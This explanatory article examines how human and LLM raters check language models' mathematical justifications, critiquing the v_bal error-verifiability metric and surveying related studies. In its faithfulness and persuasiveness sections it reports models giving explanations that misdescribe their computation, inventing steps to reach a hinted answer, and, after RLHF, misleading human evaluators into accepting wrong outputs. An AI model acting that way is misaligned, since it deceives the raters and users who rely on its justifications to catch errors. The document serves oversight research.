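# Making a language model's mathematical justifications checkable by human raters

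## The task of checking a model's mathematics

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer a mathematics problem by writing out some working and then stating a result. Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought. It helps the model answer correctly. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a fairly small model to give its answer without working, its score on school word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Readers who don't know the answer can also use the working to try to judge whether the result is right. Working that a model shows the reader before its final answer is called a justification. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well a justification supports that judgement, a quality they call error verifiability.

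A small shopping problem shows the difficulty. Pens cost 3 for $2. Maya buys 12 pens with 25% off and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get? A correct solution runs:

> 1. Twelve pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × $2 = $8.
> 2. The 25% discount takes off $2, so Maya pays $8 − $2 = $6.
> 3. Maya's change is $20 − $6 = $14.

And a wrong one:

> 1. Twelve pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 × $2 = $8.
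> 2. The 25% discount takes off $5, so Maya pays $8 − $5 = $3.
> 3. Maya's change is $20 − $3 = $17.

The slip is in step 2. The $5 is 25% of the $20 note, whereas the discount applies to the $8 price. Nothing in the wording gives this away, since the two solutions use the same words and differ only in their numbers. Every subtraction in the wrong version is correct, and $5 really is a quarter of an amount in the question, so a reader who only redoes the sums on the page will pass it. To catch the mistake, the reader has to ask what the 25% is 25% of, and the sentence leaves that out. (It might also strike someone that $5 off $8 is a very generous discount, but nothing prompts the thought.)

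Real model output contains slips like this. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a results page from a company that evaluates models, reproduces one attempt to simplify 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly reduces the sum to 3 plus three squared cotangents. It then states that the squared cotangents total 8, but its own numerical check gives their values as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, which add up to about 9. Directly below that check, the model gives 11 as its answer instead of the correct 12.

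### What the rater sees and decides

A rater is a person, or a language model standing in for one (an LLM rater), who decides whether a given answer is correct. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a model responds to a question *q* with a justification *j* followed by a final answer *a*, and the rater marks *a* as correct or incorrect. Many models also reason in text that the user never sees. The justification *j* excludes this hidden reasoning, because it can't help someone who can't see it.

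Zhu and colleagues use two settings. In the answer-only setting, the rater gets the question and the answer, which for the pens problem is that the change is $17. The rater can check this only by solving the problem. In the answer-plus-justification setting, the rater also gets the three steps. Comparing verdicts across the settings gives some idea of how the justification helps or hinders the rater.

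The conditions of checking matter too. Zhu and colleagues barred their human participants from using scratch paper, calculators, search engines and chatbots, and allowed about three minutes for each problem, with a four-minute limit. These conditions are closer to how someone reads a chatbot's reply than to how a referee reads a proof. The researchers prompted their LLM raters to answer with a single "Yes" or "No".

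In training on human feedback, developers use judgements like these to build a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's outputs in bulk. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They picked out solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best reward model rated highly, because human labels are most useful where the reward model is wrong. If the rater also misses the error, the wrong label goes into the training data.

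Teachers also check mathematical justifications when they mark exams, and models may take over some of this work. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders. The most common case is probably the least formal one, in which a user must decide whether to act on a chatbot's reply. Unlike a teacher, who has a marking scheme, the user has only the justification and whatever mathematics they remember.

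### Judging an answer and locating the error

Experiments score two tasks separately: deciding whether an answer such as $17 is right, and naming the step where the solution goes wrong, which is known as error localisation. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), error localisation means that the checker receives a problem and a solution split into steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, and must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. The correct output for the wrong pens solution is 1, which refers to the second step because the count starts from zero.

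The task is to find the earliest error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, in "$20 − $3 = $17", the subtraction is correct, but the $3 carried over from the previous step is wrong. Two competent people could label this step differently, but both should agree that the first error is in the step before it.

Locating an error tends to be harder than detecting one. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave several models school-level solutions that each contained one error. GPT-3.5, already an older model at the time, detected the error in 54.7% of the solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 14.7%. GPT-4 scored 93.0% and 84.3%. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a gap in people too. Undergraduates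 tested on plain text scored 73.5% on judging whether a solution was correct and 66.1% on finding the wrong step.

The two tasks can also have different right answers. Suppose a solution to the pens problem takes off $2 "because a set of pens costs $2". That reasoning is invalid, but 25% of $8 is also $2, so the solution still arrives at $14. A rater judging the answer should accept it, while a rater looking for errors should flag step 2. Zheng and colleagues found that, among model-written solutions with correct final answers, the share with at least one faulty step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 18.8% on high-school competition problems and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Models less often derive the correct result and then write down a different one. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language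 Models*, checked 583 wrong answers by hand and found 37 such cases.

When there is an answer key, a computer can judge the answer by comparing two numbers, and a reader is needed only to locate mistakes in the solution. Lightman and colleagues point out that if there is no key, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake or concluding that it has none.

It is debatable how much easier checking a solution is than solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues treat verifying and solving as distinct skills, and compare their participants to people reviewing someone else's code. But Zheng and colleagues' annotators, who all had doctoral-level mathematics, became hesitant whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem, even though they weren't asked to solve it. The comparison to code review seems about right for easy problems, but on hard ones checking starts to involve solving the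 problem.

### GSM8K and MATH500

Most of the evidence on checkability comes from two collections of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 8,500 human-written word problems similar to the pens problem. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, a baker makes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, who get 6 each.

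MATH is harder, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, divided into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues reproduce a problem from the top level, in which a car covers 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The task is to find the return speed, which is 36 miles per hour. The whole trip takes 240/45 hours, or 5 hours 20 minutes, and the outward leg takes 2 hours, leaving 3 hours 20 minutes for the 120 miles back. The car spends longer on the slow leg, so the average speed isn't halfway between the two speeds, as it would have to be for the tempting answer of 30 to be right. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that a computer science PhD student scored around 40% on MATH, and that the best models scored about 5% when it was released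 in 2021.

MATH500 is a subset of MATH. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training data, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. Other researchers then adopted this smaller test set.

### How solutions go wrong

Li and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of error. Four of them cover most of what can happen to the pens problem:

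| Kind of error | What goes wrong | In the pens problem | Change given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The arithmetic is wrong | $20 − $6 = $16 | $16 |
| Misread quantity ("context value") | A number gets attached to the wrong thing | 25% of the $20 note | $17 |
| Missing step | The solution skips something necessary | No discount at all | $12 |
| Wrong operation | One operator is wrong | Adds the $2 discount to the price | $10 |

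These errors call for different kinds of checking. A reader can catch the first with a calculator. To catch the missing step, the reader has to go back to the question and notice that the solution never mentions the discount. The misread quantity also requires going back to the question, but it is harder to catch because the solution mentions the discount and appears to have dealt with it.

The boundaries between kinds of error are unclear, and a stricter classifier might call the $17 solution a misused formula. Zheng and colleagues decided not to ask their annotators to name the kind of error, because they thought the errors would be too hard to sort consistently.

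The mix of errors changes on harder problems. Yoshida and colleagues studied 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, gave on the MATH test set. They found logical errors in 230, misunderstandings of the problem in 185 and slips in arithmetic or algebra in 135, with some solutions counted more than once. The most frequent single fault, with 77 cases, was using a theorem where it does not apply or mishandling its conclusion. Numerical miscalculation accounted for 61. A rater who checks only the arithmetic would therefore miss most of the errors at this level.

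The source of the errors also affects how well a result applies to ordinary use. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a single error of a given type into each of a set of correct solutions, and Zhou and colleagues used these errors in their study of human readers. This method gives clean labels and an even spread of error types. Zheng and colleagues instead collected mistakes that models had made unprompted. These are messier, and one solution can contain several.

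### Why check models that are usually right

Current models have little trouble with GSM8K or MATH500. On GSM8K, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) records 93.6% for the smallest model in an older Claude family and 97.0% for the two larger ones, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes the test as a "saturated legacy benchmark". The scores don't seem to rest on memorised patterns. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* added a stray number to school problems, and accuracy dropped by at most 2 points as long as the number was truly irrelevant. On MATH500, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in January 2026, at 96.4%, and has since stopped running the test on new models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MATH500 score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) put 100 much harder questions from a workshop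 to new models in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 91.

Research on checking needs wrong answers to study, but strong models produce few of them. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of MATH500 questions correctly, which would leave about three mistakes in a sample of 200. Much of their work therefore relies on small open models such as Llama3.1-8B, which scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 46.5% on MATH500. It is hard to tell from such data whether raters would do as well with the rarer mistakes of a frontier model.

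Checking is now needed for mathematics that has no answer key. Models produce new results, including solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős and, according to Skuse, a publishable calculation in arithmetic geometry by Google DeepMind's Aletheia system. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 included an acknowledgment of AI use, up from 4% in April. Computers have formally verified some of the Erdős solutions, but a proof in ordinary prose still needs a reader who can follow it, and for some results few people can.

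High benchmark scores offer limited reassurance about a model's reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that most mathematics benchmarks grade the final answer and ignore whether the argument supports it, yet a proof has to be judged by its argument. The many faulty steps that Zheng and colleagues found behind correct answers came from models of 2024 and earlier. Newer models may well make fewer such errors, but a score based on final answers can't show that.

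Expert readers do not fully solve the problem either, because they often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution to every problem, which someone reading a new proof would not have. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the model-written solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed on where the first error was. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 66.7% of those for grade-school problems and 47.8% for Omni-MATH problems.

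## Error verifiability and how it is measured

Zhu and colleagues define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification lets a rater assess whether the answer is correct. By this definition, error verifiability depends on the rater as well as the justification. For example, a shopkeeper would probably question a $5 discount on $8 worth of pens, but a ten-year-old might not. Any score therefore applies to a particular set of justifications and a particular set of raters.

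To compute a score, Zhu and colleagues record three values for each answer:

- *G* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *c*₀ is 1 if the rater's verdict in the answer-only setting is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- *c*ⱼ is 1 if the rater's verdict in the answer-plus-justification setting is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Both *c* values track whether the verdict is correct, so a rater who rejects $17 as Maya's change earns a 1.

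The average of *c*ⱼ is the rater's accuracy with the justification in view. It depends heavily on how often the model is right, and it may be high only because the sample contains many answers that are easy to judge with any justification or none. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The last column below gives their results for Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K.

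| Cell | Answer | Answer-only verdict | What the justification should do | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | Expose the error | 0.424 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | Leave the rejection standing | 0.827 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | Win the rater over | 0.827 |
| TP | Right | Accepted | Leave the acceptance standing | 0.951 |

Each cell's score is the average of *c*ⱼ over the answers in that cell. The overall score, v_bal (for "balanced verifiability"), gives the cells equal weight:

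> v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

For Tulu3.1-8B this comes to (0.424 + 0.827 + 0.827 + 0.951) / 4 = 0.757. The figures are averages over three LLM raters, one small model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These justifications do worst in the FP cell, at 0.424. After reading the justifications, the raters still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they had accepted when they saw only the answer.

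The FP and TN cells cover wrong answers, and the TP and FN cells cover right ones. Training methods for checkable solutions similarly divide their requirements into soundness (a checker cannot be made to accept incorrect solutions) and completeness (it accepts correct ones).

### What plain accuracy hides

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer that comes with a justification. The rater's accuracy is 0.90, but they never catch a mistake. Their cell scores are 0 for FP, 0 for TN, 1 for FN and 1 for TP, so v_bal is 0.5.

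Something close to this happened with DeepSeek-V3 on MATH500. When shown the justification, the LLM raters accepted more than 97% of the model's right answers but caught only 1.4% of the wrong answers in the FP cell and 28.7% of those in the TN cell. Since the model was right 98.5% of the time, the raters' plain accuracy must have been well over 90%, but their v_bal was 0.567.

Because v_bal weights right and wrong answers equally, it does not estimate how often a user will reach the correct verdict. DeepSeek-V3's answers are nearly always right, so half of v_bal rests on cases that its users will rarely see. Equal weighting seems sensible for testing whether justifications expose errors, but someone deciding how far to trust a chatbot would want both v_bal and accuracy.

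The formula also requires all four cells to be non-empty. If a rater accepts everything in the answer-only setting too, the TN and FN cells are empty and v_bal is undefined without a rule for that case.

### How to read a score of 0.5

A rater who tosses a coin in the answer-plus-justification setting scores 0.5 in each cell, and so has a v_bal of 0.5, which Zhu and colleagues describe as random-level verification. A rater whose answer-only verdicts all stay the same when the justification is added also has a v_bal of 0.5, because wrong verdicts stay wrong and correct ones stay correct, and the cells score 0, 1, 0 and 1. This second rater might be right 95% of the time, so it is safer to read 0.5 as meaning that the verdicts with the justification carry no new information about correctness than as meaning that the rater is guessing.

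Some algebra makes this reading exact. Take all the answers that the rater accepted in the answer-only setting. Among these, find the share of right answers that the rater accepts with the justification, and subtract the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts with it. Do the same for the answers that the rater at first rejected. Then

> v_bal = ½ + ¼ (gap among answers first accepted + gap among answers first rejected)

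For Tulu3.1-8B, the first gap is 0.951 − 0.576 = 0.375 and the second is 0.827 − 0.173 = 0.654. A quarter of their sum is 0.257, and adding this to 0.5 gives 0.757 again.

A justification can't raise v_bal merely by making raters more or less willing to accept answers. The second verdict has to separate right answers from wrong ones in a way that the first did not. Suppose confident prose turns half of all rejections into acceptances, equally often for right and wrong answers. The rater now accepts many more wrong answers, but also many more right ones. The cells score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so v_bal stays at 0.5. The same holds for any proportion, and for a justification that turns acceptances into rejections equally often for right and wrong answers.

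### High scores without a helpful justification

The second verdict can carry new information for reasons unrelated to the justification. Suppose a rater ignores the justification and solves each problem afresh in both settings, with an independent 80% chance of a correct verdict each time. The rater's accuracy is 80% with or without the justification. Yet the second verdict is correct 80% of the time in every cell, so v_bal is 0.8, higher than Tulu3.1-8B's score.

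This is regression to the mean. The cells group answers by whether the rater's first verdict was right, which was partly luck. On the second attempt, the rater corrects 80% of the earlier mistakes and gets 20% of the earlier successes wrong. There were four times as many successes as mistakes, so the two changes cancel in the plain accuracy but not in v_bal, which weights the cells equally.

| Rater's behaviour once the justification is in view | FP | TN | FN | TP | v_bal |
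|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps every answer-only verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeats the earlier verdict half the time, otherwise judges afresh at 80% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Ignores the justification and judges afresh at 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Obeys a note that marks exactly the wrong answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

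Real raters are probably closer to the third row than the fourth, since people who fail to solve a problem once tend to fail again. Even so, a justification that nobody read gets a fairly high score of 0.65.

Subtracting a baseline, the usual remedy for this sort of problem, doesn't help here. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used it in tests of whether people can predict a model's behaviour, measuring their accuracy first without explanations and then with them. In this case, the answer-only verdicts score 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the four cells by construction, so the baseline is always 0.5 and subtracting it only lowers every score by 0.5. A better control would run the answer-only setting twice and treat the second run as if it had included a justification. The resulting v_bal would be the score that real justifications need to exceed.

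The problem matters much less in comparisons between two justifications for the same answer. Rewriting a justification changes neither the answer nor the answer-only verdict, so each answer stays in its cell and both versions' scores are inflated by the same amount. The difference between the scores therefore gives some information about the justifications, even if neither score is very informative alone.

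Zhu and colleagues' LLM raters also work differently in the two settings. In the answer-only setting, they can write up to 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before the verdict. In the answer-plus-justification setting, they must reply "Yes" or "No" at once. The researchers chose this pairing because it agreed best with human verdicts in a small study. But if a rater rejects an answer after reasoning and accepts it when made to reply immediately, the cause may be the missing reasoning rather than the justification. This could account for some of the loss in the TN cell.

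### Notes that give the verdict away

The last row of the table is the most problematic for anyone trying to improve v_bal. Suppose a rewriter adds "this is wrong" to every justification that leads to a wrong answer and to no others. A rater who trusts the note gets every verdict right, so v_bal reaches 1.0 even though the steps are no easier to check.

Such a note, if reliable, would still help a user decide whether to act on an answer. But the user would have to trust whoever wrote it, with no way to tell a good warning from a false alarm. A note that says "the 25% should come off the $8 price, and this step takes it off the $20 note" can be checked against the question, unlike one that only says "this is wrong". v_bal does not distinguish between the two notes if raters obey both.

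Zhu and colleagues' main rewriting method for mathematics has the rewriter note likely errors in the steps. Some of these notes may help raters check the working, while others may only give them a verdict.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied a similar problem. They wanted to measure whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its output, but an explanation can do so trivially by restating the output, which they call leakage. To account for this, they test whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, with the question hidden, and divide the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group, they compute how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions over seeing the question alone. Then they average the two groups' results equally, whatever the groups' sizes. They don't regard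 leakage as a fault in itself, and they estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and about 97% in another.

v_bal has no such control. One could borrow theirs and check whether raters reach the same verdict when the question is hidden. In mathematics it would be a rough check, since a slip like $20 − $6 = $16 is visible without the question, but it would at least pick out the bare verdicts.

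### A score for the verdict only

v_bal scores the yes-or-no verdict on the final answer, and error localisation plays no part in it. Zhu and colleagues did ask people to name the faulty step, but only in the screening test for their human study. In the study itself participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. A rater who rejects the $17 solution because $17 "seems like a lot" earns the same credit as one who spots the misapplied 25%.

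Careful reading can even lower v_bal, because a rater who rejects a solution for a bad step is marked wrong if the final answer is correct. This would make v_bal the wrong measure for proofs, and it could matter a good deal on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 32.2% of the solutions with correct final answers to OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

### How steady the score is

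Zhu and colleagues report v_bal for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K in three places, as 0.757, 0.788 and 0.839. Most of the variation is in the FP cell, where the values are 0.424, 0.506 and 0.656. They don't explain the differences. The same model's scores on MATH500 are much closer together, at 0.778 and 0.782.

Small cells are a likely cause. The researchers drew 200 questions from each benchmark. Tulu3.1-8B gets about 88% of GSM8K right, so about 24 of its 200 answers would be wrong, and these are divided between the FP and TN cells. If they split evenly, one changed verdict moves that rater's FP score by 8 points and v_bal by 2. On MATH500 the model is wrong about half the time, so the score rests on around 100 wrong answers and is steadier. The results tables give neither the number of answers in each cell nor a margin of error, so a reader can't easily tell which differences are real. The spread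 of 0.082 on GSM8K is larger than the 0.048 gain that Zhu and colleagues report from their rewriting method for this model, although that gain at least compares versions of the same answers.

Comparisons between models are weaker still. A stronger model gets different questions wrong, and its mistakes are likely to be subtler and on harder problems. Raters may therefore miss them more often even if both models write equally clearly. Sorting by *c*₀ controls for some of this, but it only separates the answers a rater got right from those they got wrong, so errors within a cell can still differ a lot in how hard they are to see.

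### Faithfulness

Error verifiability overlaps with several older ideas about explanations, and papers use the terms differently. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), for example, uses "verifiability" for a score averaged over pairs of sender and receiver models. Its score of 96.6 for GSM8K has no bearing on v_bal.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an unfaithful explanation that is easy to check. Researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another determined the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anyone can check that method: 6 + 9 is 15,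 write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The explanation correctly justifies 95, although it misdescribes how the model computed it.

The reverse can also happen. If a model actually took 25% of the $20 note, then "the 25% discount takes off $5" accurately records its mistake, but a reader may still miss it.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each written step contributes to the model's answer. They cut a solution off after a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points. One geometry solution contained two similar sentences that began with "Alternatively" and suggested a possible error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from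 about 52% to about 94%.

Steps that affected the model's answer were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one test set, and solutions to GSM8K and MATH500 problems were less likely to contain any than solutions to harder competition problems. LLM judges that read the text identified these steps better than chance, but scored far below the maximum the measurements allowed. This is a problem for anyone who reads a solution to learn how a model thinks, but less of a problem for a rater. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect on a model that would have reached the answer anyway. For example, a reader may be unable to follow a solution without the step "Twelve pens make 4 sets of 3", even if that step has no effect on the model.

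Faithfulness still matters for checking. Anthropic found that Claude, given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, sometimes worked backwards and invented intermediate steps that led to it. If the hinted answer is wrong, at least one of those steps must be false or fail to follow, so a reader can in principle find the error. But it may be harder to find than an accidental mistake, because the steps were chosen to reach that answer.

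### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and then predicts the model's outputs for other inputs. A good explanation in this setup is general (it supports predictions about new inputs) and precise (those predictions match what the model does). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or an LLM judge making the predictions.

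Simulatability differs from error verifiability because a reader can predict a model's answers without judging whether they are correct, which a rater must do. In the round-trip problem from MATH, suppose the model explains that the average speed for the trip is halfway between the two speeds, and so gives a return speed of 30 miles per hour. A reader who believes this rule can predict the model's answer for any other pair of speeds. The explanation is highly simulatable for that reader, who will also accept the wrong answer. Conversely, the correct solution to the pens problem lets a reader confirm that Maya gets $14 but gives little indication of whether the model will handle the next discount correctly.

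Training can also produce explanations that sound informative but predict poorly. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained models gave confident, specific accounts of what would change their behaviour that were often wrong. These accounts helped weaker models predict the trained models' outputs but made stronger models worse at it. If mathematical justifications behave similarly, results from one kind of LLM rater could be misleading about how useful a justification is to another kind.

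### Persuasiveness

A persuasive justification makes a rater more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The clearest measurements come from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used questions about images instead of mathematics. Fourteen models judged proposed answers with and without a supporting explanation. Plain explanations cut the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. Arguments that deliberately used persuasion techniques had almost exactly the same effect.

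The explanations also cut the rejection of right answers, from 23.3% to 12.6% for the plain ones. As a result the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and for one judge it rose even as that judge caught fewer mistakes. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well someone tells two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. If *R*_wrong and *R*_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

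> discriminability = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right)
> criterion = ½ [z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)]

Discriminability measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Plain explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average but did not clearly change discriminability. The effect was largest in the open models, and two of the six proprietary models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

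In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate the chance that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that ordinary training pushes justifications in this direction. They tracked two small models through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, and then preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of responses marked better and worse. They compared the two stages for each model on four benchmarks. In all eight comparisons, the TN score fell by 2 to 6 points after preference optimisation, meaning that raters were less likely to reject wrong answers. The consistency is impressive given how noisy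 single scores are, but more persuasive justifications aren't the only possible explanation. Preference optimisation also raised Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.9% to 82.2%, so the remaining wrong answers were probably harder to recognise.

That objection is weaker against *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are predicted to prefer, and had human evaluators judge the outputs within 3 to 10 minutes. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the evaluators' rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long reading passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

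## How well people and stand-in models judge answers

Zhu and colleagues computed their v_bal scores from the verdicts of LLM raters. To check whether these raters were a fair substitute for people, they had undergraduates and LLM raters judge the same answers in a small study.

### Nineteen undergraduates and forty answers

The study used a model's responses to 40 MATH500 problems, with ten right and ten wrong final answers at each of difficulty levels 3 and 4 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues screened candidates with six model-written solutions, one to a GSM8K problem and five to MATH500 problems. Candidates had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, name the faulty step. To qualify, they had to pass the GSM8K item and at least four of the MATH500 items. Nineteen students completed the study.

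Each participant judged eight answers in the answer-only setting and eight in the answer-plus-justification setting, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. A seventeenth item contained an obvious error to check attention, and all 19 participants rejected it. Participants earned between RMB 60 and RMB 100, depending mainly on their accuracy. They worked without scratch paper and had up to four minutes per item, but few seem to have needed the full time, since sessions averaged 27 minutes for all 17 items.

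The student participants judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. Accepting every answer would have scored 50%, so the students were good at the task, but the justifications didn't improve their accuracy.

The drop is too small to interpret. Nineteen people judging eight answers each gives 152 judgements per setting (slightly fewer in practice, because some items went unanswered). The two accuracies therefore amount to about 127 and 123 correct verdicts. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* judgements is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

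> without the justification: √(0.836 × 0.164 / 152) ≈ 0.030
>
> with the justification: √(0.809 × 0.191 / 152) ≈ 0.032
>
> for the difference: √(0.030² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.044

The difference of 0.027 is well under one standard error, and a 95% interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several people judged each problem and a hard problem can mislead all of them. A difference of four verdicts is too small to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that justifications "can hurt". The data do make a large benefit unlikely, at least for students this capable.

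### Readers who can't solve the problem

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the justifications added little because the participants could already assess the answers. If so, justifications should help weaker readers more. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested such readers. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. These problems are well beyond most school leavers. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were wrong.

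| What the group saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

With only the answer, people did barely better than a coin toss. Every kind of explanation came with higher accuracy. (The raw reasoning is the text that the definition of a justification leaves out, although some chatbots do display it.)

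In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points, practically the same as the 20.8 points for the two-sided explanation. These figures suggest that the paper's conclusion is too strong when it says that reasoning traces persuade readers without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Persuading without informing better describes the one-sided argument, which also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. Only the rises of about 14 points in the acceptance of right answers are as large as two standard errors.

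Participants also rated how well they knew each problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best when shown the answer alone, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% when shown the raw reasoning. Those who couldn't solve the problem did better with the reasoning (58.9%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). These subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

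People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When participants called the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. So asking users whether they like a justification could easily lead to choosing the wrong one.

Results from outside mathematics are mixed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations let people check AI answers faster with no overall loss of accuracy, though people relied on the AI more when its answer was a list or a summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. A reader of mathematics has the question as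 evidence but must also be able to redo the step, which many of Palod and colleagues' participants probably couldn't do.

### Agreeing on the faulty step

Experts who correctly judge an argument's conclusion often can't identify the flaw in the argument. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed programmers code and an argument about whether it worked. The programmers correctly judged whether the argument's conclusion was right in 92.2% of cases. When the conclusion was wrong, their description of the flaw matched the reference description only 59.6% of the time. When the conclusion was right but the reasoning was bad, the match rate fell to 26.4%. A language model decided whether the descriptions matched, so some of the mismatches may be due to wording. *FindTheFlaws* has no human baseline for its mathematics problems.

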